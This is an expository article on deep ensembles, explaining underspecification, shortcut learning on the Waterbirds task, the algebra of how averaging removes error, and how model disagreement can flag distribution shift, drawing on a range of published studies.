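# Deep ensembles and model disagreement as protection against underspecification

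## What is underspecification, and why train several models?

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained separately on the same task, whose predictions are averaged into one. Engineers build ensembles mainly because the average tends to be more accurate than a typical member. Ensembles can also reveal some errors when the correct answer is unknown, because if two networks answer the same question differently, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement might therefore serve as a warning, and it seems best suited to catching underspecification, where the training data do not determine what a network will do on new kinds of input.

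The usual way to build a classifier is to collect labelled examples, set some aside at random, fit a network to the rest and measure its accuracy on the held-out examples. These come from the same source as the training examples, so a good score is evidence only that the network should do about as well on more data from that source. In use, the data often come from a different source, such as a new camera or another hospital. A difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. Data from the training source are called in-distribution, and data from a different source are called out-of-distribution.

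D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data. One of them may be what the engineer wanted, but the pipeline selects on held-out performance alone, so chance determines which one it returns.

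The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 per day with a D of five days gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of ten days. Both pairs fit the early cases equally well but forecast different epidemics. In the paper's simulation, two such fits predicted peak infections orders of magnitude apart.

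Underspecification looks similar to a more familiar failure, in which the training data favour the wrong model. For example, doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, and a classifier trained on such photographs can come to rely on the ink. A network that ignored the ink would score worse on held-out photographs, so every well-trained network should share the defect. With underspecification, retraining gives a network with different defects. This difference matters for ensembles because only defects that vary between networks can produce disagreement.

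### Fifty networks that differ only in their seed

To test how much chance in training matters, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier, a standard ResNet-50 network, fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the random parts of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The fifty networks had nearly the same accuracy on held-out ImageNet photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

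The researchers then ran stress tests, which evaluate the networks on inputs chosen to probe behaviour that the held-out score does not cover. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times the spread on clean images. The held-out score correlated only weakly with accuracy on the corrupted images, so it was little help in picking the networks that would do best on them. Some corruptions had less effect. When the brightness was changed, for example, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

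Networks with similar accuracy can still disagree about many individual images. A further test used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The fifty networks averaged 25.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but any two of them gave different answers on an average of 50.9% of the images. On ImageNet photographs of the same classes, they disagreed on 24.5%.

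The pattern persists in newer systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recogniser built on a language model six times, each with a different random seed. Word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out audiobook recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection of speech. The seed with the best held-out score was the worst on Common Voice. All six runs began from identical weights, so the seed mainly affected the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Training on more data with greater variety weakened the seed's effect on accuracy gaps between groups of speakers but did not remove it.

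### The bird task

A small artificial problem called Waterbirds illustrates what the competing models might be doing. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of open water or forest. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land.

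Two rules fit these data well. The bird rule classifies by the animal, and the background rule classifies by the scenery, which gives the right label for 95% of any data with the same mix. The link between scenery and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not in all the data the model will be used on. A rule that relies on such a link is called a shortcut.

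Nothing in the pictures indicates that the animal is what matters. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, make this point with a similar example of birds in nature, and add that for traffic signs it can be sensible to prioritise colour or texture over shape. The engineer has to supply the knowledge of which features matter.

Sagawa and colleagues built a test set to expose the background rule, with each kind of bird appearing equally often on water and on land. They report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model handles worst. After ordinary training, a network reached 97.3% on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, and 60.0% on its worst group. A second network, trained for a single pass through the data, reached 93.8% and 6.7%. It is close to a pure background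 rule, which would score 95% and 0%. The two networks differ by only 3.5 points on average, so comparing averages alone would hide the 53-point gap in worst-group accuracy.

A trained network can classify bird images accurately using mostly the background, as long as the background matches the bird. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tested this by blanking out the image regions that the model normally used, which left mostly background. The model still scored 90.6% and 97.3% on the two groups where bird and background match, but it scored 30.3% and 34.5% on the two mismatched groups.

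The bird task is a slightly impure case of underspecification. About 5% of the training images contradict the background rule, so in principle the data favour the bird rule. But when the bird is hard to make out, the background predicts the label better on held-out data, as in the ink problem. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses a stricter variant that deletes the mismatched training images. The two rules then fit equally well, and the worst-group accuracy of a method designed to raise it dropped from 82.2% to 27.6%.

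### How to build a deep ensemble

Suppose an engineer can't tell which rule a network has picked up. Training several and comparing them is an obvious thing to try. The standard recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*:

1. Choose a training loss that a network minimises, in expectation, by reporting the true probabilities. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, already has this property.
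2. Give each of M networks its own random initial weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train every network on the whole training set, with its own random ordering of the examples. The networks never interact, so they can train in parallel.
4. For a new input x, average the predicted probabilities: p(y|x) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(y|x), where pₘ(y|x) is the probability that member m gives to class y.
5. Measure how far the members spread around that average. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add up the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from each member's prediction to the average. The sum is zero when all members predict the same probabilities.

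The recipe also has an optional step, adversarial training, which adds copies of the training examples with small changes chosen to raise the loss. It helped on some datasets and was not needed on others.

Bagging, an older method, trains each member on its own random resample of the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples and neural networks do better with more data. The members of a standard deep ensemble therefore see the same examples and differ only in their initial weights and the order of the data. The method assumes that these two sources of randomness make the members different enough.

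Averaging an ensemble's predictions discards information about how much its members disagree. For example, an ensemble of five might give two images the same average probability of 0.6 for "waterbird". On the first image, all five members predict 0.6, so the variance among them is 0. On the second, three members predict 1 and two predict 0, so the variance is 0.24. The average of 0.6 reflects shared uncertainty on the first image and disagreement between confident members on the second.

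### Three ways to use the members

People use ensembles for three purposes, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

Averaging is meant to reduce error, because when members make different mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cut the error rate from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but using ten lowered it only to 18.7%. Averaging can also improve calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a calibrated model makes a thousand predictions with 80% confidence, about 800 of them are correct. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being very accurate, for example by being right 60% of the time and always stating 60% confidence.

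When the models disagree on an input, a system can treat this as a warning and decline to answer or pass the case to a person. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then tested it on letters, for which no answer could be right. Its predictions became less certain, and its members disagreed more on images that looked unlike the training digits. They agreed most on the letter I, which they all got wrong because it resembles a 1.

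Disagreement over a whole dataset can serve as an estimate of the error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks from different seeds and counted how often their predicted classes differed on unlabelled test images. This disagreement rate came close to the networks' actual error rate on several image datasets. The two rates don't have to match. Two networks with an error rate of 10% could disagree on anything from 0% of inputs, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if their mistakes never overlap. Jiang and colleagues proved that the rates match, on average over training runs, when the ensemble is calibrated on the data in question. After a distribution shift, nobody can check that calibration without labels.

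### What happens when all five members are wrong together

An ensemble's accuracy depends heavily on whether its members make the same mistakes. A simple example is an ensemble of five models that choose between two classes by majority vote instead of averaging their probabilities.

Suppose each of five members is wrong on 20% of inputs, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when three, four or five members are wrong, which has probability 10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵, or about 5.8%. All five are wrong together on only about 3 inputs in 10,000, so nearly every majority mistake comes with at least one dissenting vote as a warning.

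Now put five members on the bird task, with a test set in which half the images are mismatched, and suppose all five follow the background rule exactly. They are right on every matching image and wrong on every mismatched one. The vote changes nothing, and no member ever dissents. A mixed ensemble, with three members on the background rule and two that recognise the bird perfectly, falls in between:

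| Five members | Average error of a member | Error of the majority | Inputs with any disagreement | Disagreement rate of an average pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20% | 5.8% | 67% | 32% |
| Three use the background, two the bird | 30% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| All use the background | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In the mixed ensemble, majority voting is less accurate than picking a member at random, because the members that use the background rule outvote the others whenever they disagree. Disagreement is still a perfect warning sign here, since the members disagree on exactly the images that the majority gets wrong. The disagreement rate also happens to equal the members' average error in this example, but this doesn't hold in the other cases. When errors are independent, the disagreement rate is higher than the average error, and when all members share a shortcut, it is zero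 even though the ensemble is wrong half the time.

Which row describes a real ensemble depends on whether changing the seed changes the rule that a network learns. According to *Agree to Disagree* (2022), networks after ordinary training tend to overuse the background because of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the simplest feature that predicts the label. Changing the seed does not make the background any less simple, so networks trained on the bird task with different seeds may all rely on it.

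Experiments in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) confirm this on synthetic data. When several features were equally simple and predictive, networks trained from different seeds relied on different features, and ensembling improved accuracy by roughly 15% with five members and 20% with ten. On a dataset without that balance, the members misclassified the same instances, and accuracy was 75% with three, five or ten members.

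Changing the random seed sometimes changes which shortcut a model learns, even in large models. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from five seeds, fine-tuned each copy twenty times to judge whether sentences are similar in meaning, and measured how strongly each resulting model associated professions with men or women. The correlation between those associations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across runs, so models in an ensemble drawn from these runs would disagree on some inputs. But Teney and colleagues, who wanted networks that rely on different features, write that different initial weights do not always produce significantly different models, so they added a term to the training loss that penalizes similarity between the networks.

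## How much error does averaging remove?

The five-member examples above used majority votes, but a standard deep ensemble averages probabilities. Some ways of scoring probabilities have an exact formula for how much error this averaging removes. The easiest case is the Brier score, which is the sum, over all classes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others). It ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for the worst possible one.

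### Disagreement is the error removed

Write pₘ for the probabilities that member m gives to the classes, p̄ for the average over the M members, and y for the truth. Each member's error splits into its distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth:

pₘ − y = (pₘ − p̄) + (p̄ − y)

Squaring both sides and adding up over the classes gives

‖pₘ − y‖² = ‖pₘ − p̄‖² + ‖p̄ − y‖² + 2(pₘ − p̄)·(p̄ − y)

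Now average over the members. The last term drops out, because the deviations pₘ − p̄ sum to zero, which leaves

members' mean score − ensemble's score = (1/M) Σ ‖pₘ − p̄‖²

The right-hand side is the variance of the members' predictions, added up over the classes.

Suppose two members assign "waterbird" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to a picture of a waterbird. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.26. The ensemble averages the probabilities to 0.7 and scores 0.18. The variance of the members' probabilities is 0.04 for each of the two classes, or 0.08 in total, which equals the difference between the mean score and the ensemble's score.

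Krogh and Vedelsby proved this result for regression in 1994, according to Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022), which compares ensembles with larger single networks, also gives the Brier version, but its equation has the sign reversed.

The identity compares the ensemble with its average member, which may be easy to beat. In the example, the first member alone would have had an error of 0.02, much lower than the ensemble's. The reason to average is that nobody knows in advance which member to trust.

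The variance also doesn't depend on the true label. If the bird were a landbird, the same two predictions would score 1.62 and 0.50, with a mean of 1.06, and the ensemble would score 0.98. Averaging again removes 0.08, but the remaining error is more than five times as large as before. Disagreement therefore measures the error that averaging removes. It may also track the error that remains, but this doesn't follow from the algebra and has to be tested empirically.

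### Errors that the members share

Suppose each member's prediction varies from one training run to the next with variance σ², and any two members' predictions have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is (1/M²)[Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²], which simplifies to

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

Only the second term shrinks as the ensemble grows. With σ² = 1, the variance of the average is:

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 |
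|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| No limit | 0.00 | 0.60 |

At a correlation of 0.6, averaging five members removes 32% of a single member's variance, and adding more members can raise this to at most 40%. The expected variance among the five members' predictions is also 32% of a single member's variance, so the formula agrees with the identity.

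Averaging does not reduce a bias that all members share. If every member's prediction is too high by 0.3 on average, so is the ensemble's, and this adds 0.3² to the expected squared error, on top of the variance in the table. The five networks that all follow the background rule are an extreme example, since they have no variance to remove.

An error shared by all the networks can count as bias or as correlation, depending on whether the training set is held fixed. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) sets ρ to zero for deep ensembles because the seeds are independent. This is right if the training set is fixed, and any mistake it causes in all the networks is then bias. If we also treat the training set as random, part of that mistake counts as correlation, because the networks share the same training set. The error left after averaging is the same either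 way.

The ImageNet ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues provide a rough check. The formula implies that, whatever the value of ρ, going from one member to five should help eight times as much as going from five to ten. Their error rate fell by 3.1 percentage points in the first step and 0.4 in the second, close to that ratio. On the same curve, an unlimited ensemble would still misclassify about 18.3% of images. These results are only suggestive, because the formula applies to squared error and the figures are error rates.

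Extra members can make an ensemble worse if they duplicate existing ones. Mattei and Garreau give the example of two independent models plus a copy of the first. On average, the three do no better than the original two, and usually do worse, because the copy gives the first model's errors more weight without adding a different prediction.

### Log loss and accuracy

Classifiers usually train on log loss (the cross-entropy of the standard recipe), which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. A similar identity holds for log loss, but only if the ensemble pools its predictions differently. Geometric pooling multiplies the members' probabilities for each class, takes the M-th root, and divides by the total Z so that the results sum to 1:

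p_G(y) = (1/Z) Π pₘ(y)^(1/M)

Taking logarithms shows that the pooled log loss equals the members' mean log loss plus log Z. Since Z is at most 1, the pooled loss is never higher than the mean, and the difference is −log Z. This difference equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pooled prediction to the members' predictions, which again doesn't depend on the label.

For the two members above, geometric pooling gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.75 and reduces the members' mean log loss by 0.112 (using natural logarithms), whichever bird is in the picture. The ordinary average gives 0.7 and reduces the loss by 0.043 if the bird is a waterbird and by 0.294 if it is a landbird. A deep ensemble that averages probabilities in the usual way still has a log loss no higher than its members' mean, but calculating the gain requires the true labels as well as the predictions.

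There is no such guarantee for accuracy. Suppose three members give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Two of the three are right, but the average of all three is 0.43, so the ensemble is wrong. Its Brier score is still better than the members' mean, at 0.64 against 0.75. Wood and colleagues prove that the change in error rate depends on the true labels however the members are combined, so it can't be determined from any measure of disagreement alone.

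Mattei and Garreau show that if the loss is convex, as the Brier score and log loss are, and the members are interchangeable, adding another member never raises the expected loss. Error rate isn't convex, and how it changes as the ensemble grows depends on whether an unlimited ensemble would answer correctly. They illustrate this with a network that distinguishes melanomas from benign skin growths, using Monte Carlo dropout to build the ensemble. This method makes many predictions from one network, switching off a different random set of units each time. As the ensemble grew, overall accuracy showed no clear trend. But accuracy rose on images the unlimited ensemble would get right and fell on those it would get wrong, while log loss fell on both.

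A small ensemble sometimes gets a hard image right by luck, and averaging over more networks removes this chance variation. If most training runs on the bird task produce a network that relies on the background, a larger ensemble will misclassify the mismatched images more consistently.

### Does more disagreement make a better ensemble?

Rearranged, the identity shows that an ensemble's loss equals its members' mean loss minus their disagreement. Making the members disagree more does not necessarily reduce the ensemble's loss, because changes that increase disagreement usually affect the members' own performance too. Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of smaller and larger networks on handwritten digits. The smaller networks disagreed more, but the larger ones were so much better individually that their ensemble had the better performance.

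Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested the idea on 574 ensembles, using six network designs and four image datasets. They trained the members of each ensemble together, with an extra term in the loss that either rewarded or penalised disagreement. They tried four versions of this term at a range of strengths and compared the results with ordinary training.

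Rewarding disagreement helped about three quarters of the ensembles of small networks (73% in the paper's main text, 78% in its appendix). For large networks, which people normally use, it made 61% of 134 ensembles less accurate and improved only 10%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three networks reached 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training and 70.2% with the strongest reward for disagreement. Penalising disagreement left about three quarters of the large-network ensembles at least as accurate as before, although it would be expected to hurt them.

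Abe and colleagues' explanation is that large networks are confident and correct on most images, where disagreement can only hurt. Suppose four members all give the correct class a probability of 0.99. The only way to create much disagreement is to make at least one of them worse. If one drops to 0.59, the variance rises by 0.060, but the members' mean Brier score rises by 0.084, so the ensemble's score worsens by 0.024. To help, a reward for disagreement would have to act only on images that the ensemble was going to get wrong, and these can't be identified in advance during training. The researchers found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which the reward had increased disagreement most.

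Small networks gain more from being different because they have more errors and low-confidence predictions to fix. Networks trained with squared error were another exception, and encouraging their members to differ improved 12 of 16 ensembles. Abe and colleagues had predicted this because the outputs of such networks have no upper limit, and one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

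How far these results apply to underspecification is less clear. The pattern also held on CIFAR-10.1, a second test set for one of the image datasets, but its makers followed the original collection procedure, so the shift is mild. Rewarding disagreement on the training images is also poorly suited to this problem, because competing rules such as "bird" and "background" agree on nearly all of those images. Some methods instead train for disagreement on extra, unlabelled data, and Abe and colleagues' survey of earlier work lists gains for several of them.

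Their second study avoided directly worsening the members' performance. From a pool of 304 independently trained networks, they formed over 1,000 ensembles, some from copies of one design and some from different designs of similar quality. At the same average member performance, the mixed ensembles were slightly better, as the identity implies when members disagree more without performing worse. But choosing better networks helped far more, even though the best networks made nearly identical predictions. This also held on shifted data. These results favor using the strongest available members if the only goal is a lower loss. But those ensembles disagree the least, so they may be less useful to someone who wants disagreement as a warning.

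Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured the trade-off most directly, in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They used small language models, with 2.8 to 51 million parameters, that predict text one byte at a time. They copied a partly trained model and continued training both versions on the remaining data in different orders. They also rewarded the copy for differing from the original, measuring the difference by how much geometric pooling reduces the log loss. At full strength, this reward amounts to training the copy directly to lower the pair's pooled loss.

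Across four model sizes, the reward multiplied the disagreement by 2.3 to 2.7. The members' mean loss also rose, which offset 93% to 106% of the added disagreement. For the smallest model, disagreement grew by 0.0129 bits per byte of text and the mean loss by 0.0122, so the pooled loss fell by 0.0007. At one of the larger sizes, the pooled loss rose. With ordinary averaging of probabilities, the pair got worse at all four sizes.

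Each size had only one pair of training runs, so the small net gains could easily be noise. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the pairs had shared more than half of their training. A weaker reward did slightly better in the smallest model, raising disagreement by 48% and lowering the pooled loss by 0.0009 bits per byte. This fits the argument in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) that the best amount of diversity is below the maximum.

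Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained pairs of networks separately from the start, with different seeds and no reward. In the smallest model, the two separate networks disagreed about 50% more than the pair with the full-strength reward, and their mean loss was almost the same as an ordinary pair's. Their pooled loss was 0.022 bits per byte lower, about thirty times the gain from the full-strength reward.

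## How different are networks that differ only in their random seed?

Networks trained from different seeds can disagree on many inputs even when they are about equally accurate. It isn't obvious why the seed matters so much, since the networks share a design, a dataset and a training objective. Researchers have proposed one explanation based on the geometry of the training loss and another based on the data. But there is evidence that on some datasets the seed doesn't affect which features a network uses.

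### Many solutions with the same loss

In a network's loss landscape, each point is a possible setting of the weights, and the height is the training loss. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, argue that the landscape has many low regions, and that different seeds lead to regions where the networks compute different functions.

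Fort and colleagues compared networks by their predictions rather than their weights, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its outputs. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and compared networks from different seeds with snapshots of a single training run and with perturbed copies of a finished network. The snapshots and copies mostly predicted the same classes as the original, even when their weights had moved a long way. At the same accuracy, the predictions of networks from different seeds differed much more, and this gap was wider on harder datasets and with stronger networks.

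The researchers also gave the CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average prediction, as in the standard recipe. The divergence was 0.384 among networks from different seeds, 0.153 among snapshots of one run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 among perturbed copies. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still uses this account to explain why ensembles outperform methods that explore a single region.

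*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) notes that the loss rises along a straight line between two trained networks unless they shared an early stretch of training. But curved paths of low loss connect the regions. Fort and colleagues followed one and found that the predictions changed a lot while accuracy hardly changed. This is an example of underspecification, since networks along the path have similarly low loss but compute different functions.

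Different functions can still share many mistakes. Fort and colleagues give a formula for how often two networks would disagree if their answers were unrelated. With accuracy a and C classes, the rate is

1 − a² − (1 − a)²/(C − 1)

The fifty ImageNet networks that D'Amour and colleagues tested on ObjectNet had an accuracy of 25.9%, so by this formula two of them would disagree on about 93% of the images. They actually disagreed on 50.9%. An average pair therefore gave the same answer on 49.1% of the images. Both networks could be right on at most 25.9%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%.

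### Several features, each enough on its own

The loss landscape doesn't explain what the networks learn differently. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, trace the differences to the data. A network can recognise a car from its wheels, headlights or windows alone, and most photographs of cars show all three. Once the network has learned one of these features, it classifies most of the photographs correctly, so further training does little to teach it the others.

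Their simplest example has two classes with two features each. In 80% of images, both features of the correct class are clearly visible. In another 10% only the first is, and in the last 10% only the second. Training then goes as follows:

1. The network quickly picks up one feature of each class. Its random initial weights determine which one.
2. Those features classify 90% of the training images correctly. These images now contribute almost nothing to the gradient, the signal that changes the weights.
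3. Too few images remain to teach the network another feature, so it memorises them from incidental noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training set and 90% on new images.

An ensemble fails on an image with one visible feature only if no member learned that feature. With M members, the probability of this is 1/2ᴹ, so the expected error is 20% × 1/2ᴹ, which is 10% for a single network and 0.6% for five. The calculation assumes that one member recognising its feature can outweigh the rest. In this example it can, because the image contains little of the feature the other members learned, so their scores are weak.

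Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this result for two-layer networks on artificial data with many classes, where the ensemble's error is at most about a fiftieth of a single network's. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, their ten ResNet-34 networks averaged 71.7% accuracy individually and reached 76.9% as an ensemble. When they trained the sum of ten networks as one model, it reached only 68.9%, so the ensemble's gain came from training the networks separately rather than from the extra parameters.

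The researchers also tested directly for redundant features by training new networks on the output of a fixed earlier layer, using either all of its channels or only an eighth of them. In one design, using an eighth of the channels lowered a single network's accuracy from 76.1% to 70.8%, but the ensemble's only from 80.3% to 78.8%. This suggests that a fraction of the channels is enough to classify many images, and that an ensemble can make up for much of what its members miss.

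Ensembling did not improve accuracy on artificial data drawn from bell-shaped distributions, which lack this structure, even though accuracy varied more from seed to seed there than on CIFAR-100. Different solutions are therefore not enough to make an ensemble more accurate. They also have to contain different useful information, and whether they do depends on the data.

### When one feature is easier to learn

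In the two-class example, chance decides which feature a network learns because the features are equally easy to learn, or "symmetric" in Allen-Zhu and Li's term. If one feature were much easier, every network would learn it first and classify most of the training images correctly, leaving little gradient for learning the other. The same process would then lead networks with different seeds to learn the same feature.

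*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* reports an extreme case of simplicity bias, in which ensembles relied exclusively on the simplest feature in the data. Adversarial training didn't fix the problem. The datasets were designed for the paper and contain features of sharply different complexity, so the results show that this can happen, but not how often it happens with ordinary photographs.

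### What this means for the bird task

The loss-landscape account implies that five networks trained on Waterbirds will compute five different functions, but it doesn't predict where they will differ. All five could classify birds by the background and disagree only on images where the background is ambiguous.

On the several-features account, if the bird and the background are equally easy to learn, each network learns the background with probability 1/2 and the bird otherwise. The probability that all five learn the background is then 1/32, or about 3%, so disagreement would nearly always expose the shortcut.

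Averaging would help less in the bird task than in Allen-Zhu and Li's example, where a missing feature only makes a member's prediction uncertain. In the bird task, the bird and the background can point to different answers, so a network that learned the background would confidently classify a waterbird in a forest as a landbird. If each network is equally likely to learn the bird or the background, networks that learned the background form the majority in half of all five-member ensembles.

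Simplicity bias makes it more likely that all five members share a shortcut. If the scenery is so much easier to learn that 95% of training runs rely on it, all five will rely on it in 77% of ensembles, and their predictions on the mismatched images will agree.

A real network can use both the bird and the background. The better of the two networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified 60% of its worst group correctly, so it must have used the bird to some extent. If the seed shifts the balance between the two features, ensemble members might agree on mismatched images where one cue is much stronger and disagree on those where the cues are closer in strength.

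### How much of the error can disagreement reveal?

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of the error in language models ensembling exposes, and how this changes with size. They split the avoidable loss of an average member into two parts:

members' mean loss − E = (members' mean loss − ensemble's loss) + (ensemble's loss − E)

Here E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The first bracket is the visible part, or spread, which is the loss that ensembling removes. Under geometric pooling, it depends only on how much the members disagree. The second bracket is the invisible part, which is the avoidable loss that the ensemble still has, including every mistake that all the members share.

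One of the model families in the study, DataDecide C4, has three seeds at each size, all trained on filtered web text. The researchers evaluated them on web pages from August 2026. At 1.28 billion parameters, the members' mean loss was 0.510 nats per byte (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), and the ensemble's was 0.496. Extrapolating from three members to an unlimited ensemble widens this gap, the spread, to 0.021. If E, the unavoidable loss, is 0.334, the avoidable loss is 0.176, and disagreement accounts for only about 12% of it. At 7 million parameters, the share was 5%.

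Across the model families, the spread fell roughly in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between 0.08 and 0.20. The invisible part fell faster. For DataDecide C4, the exponents were 0.162 for the spread and 0.240 for the invisible part, so a model ten times larger has 31% less spread (10^(−0.162) = 0.69) and a 42% smaller invisible part (10^(−0.240) = 0.58).

The visible share therefore grows slowly with size. Extending the fit to a trillion parameters gives 17%, or 10% to 20% depending on E. This figure is speculative because that size is almost 800 times the largest model in the fit. The larger DataDecide models also trained on more data, so the exponents combine the effects of size and data. In the researchers' own small models, however, more data changed the spread little after an early phase. Hard-to-predict words may cause the slow decline. In another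 model family, disagreement faded quickly on easy words as models grew but persisted on hard ones.

The spread is measured directly, but the invisible part depends on E, which nobody knows. The best model tested on these web pages had a loss of 0.334, so E is at most about that. The best estimate of E was 0.317, and values down to 0.260 also fitted reasonably well. If E were 0.260, the visible share at 1.28 billion parameters would be 8% instead of 12%. If E were below about 0.20, the trend for DataDecide C4 would reverse and the visible share would shrink as models grew.

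Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also separated the two main things a seed controls, the initial weights and the order of the data. In their small models, changing both increased the spread by only about 4% compared with changing the weights alone. By their fitted formula, models that share their initial weights and the first 0.5% of training, and then see the data in different orders, still have about 92% of the full spread. Either source of randomness alone therefore seems to produce almost all of the spread. On CIFAR-10, Fort and colleagues found that both contributed but that the initial weights mattered more.

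### Do large networks act as ensembles internally?

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers a possible reason why larger networks disagree less. Kirsch starts by comparing whole ensembles with each other. If networks vary independently around a common average, the variance between the average predictions of groups of twelve is one twelfth of the variance between single networks. As the groups grow, this variance approaches zero, although the networks inside each group differ as much as before.

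Kirsch showed this by dividing 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers into groups. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, disagreement between the groups on photographs of house numbers shrank towards zero. This disagreement also became a somewhat less reliable way to tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network acts like an ensemble internally, because each layer sums the signals from many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles. To test this, Kirsch trained sets of ten networks of different widths on handwritten digits. The wider networks were about as accurate as the narrow ones but disagreed less, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing.

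Kirsch then extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by learning which weights to switch off for each. They disagreed with each other nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks did. This is weak evidence for internal averaging, because the procedure rewarded the smaller networks for being different and may have created the disagreement instead of uncovering it. Kirsch says the results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it.

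Kirsch finds that larger models disagree less, as do Ravanbakhsh and colleagues. Kirsch warns that disagreement can therefore understate epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data or a better model could remove. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reply that the rest of the avoidable error falls even faster, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the total avoidable error. Both can be right, since an alarm with a disagreement threshold set for small models would go off less often with larger ones, even though disagreement accounts for a larger share of their avoidable error.

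Kirsch differs more from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues on what to expect as models keep growing. If Kirsch's hypothesis is right, very wide networks could agree almost completely while making the same error. The spread between seeds declined gradually in the language models, which included sets of three seeds at up to 9.7 billion parameters, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues leave the cause open.

Disagreement can work just as well as a warning when it is lower overall, because it only needs to be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. In Kirsch's digit experiment, the wider networks disagreed less overall, yet their disagreement separated digits from clothing slightly better. But Kirsch also cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which detection became significantly worse when similar networks were trained on CIFAR-10.

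## Do models built in different ways make different mistakes?

To get more varied mistakes than new random seeds alone provide, an engineer could combine models that also differ in architecture, dataset or training objective. The early evidence, from image classifiers, suggested that this works well.

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 ImageNet classifiers. They paired a standard ResNet-50 with other models and counted the images that exactly one of the two classified correctly. Most comparisons used only models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the results. The count was lowest when the second model was another ResNet-50 with a different seed. It was higher when the second model had different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), higher still with a different architecture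 or training objective, and highest with a different training dataset.

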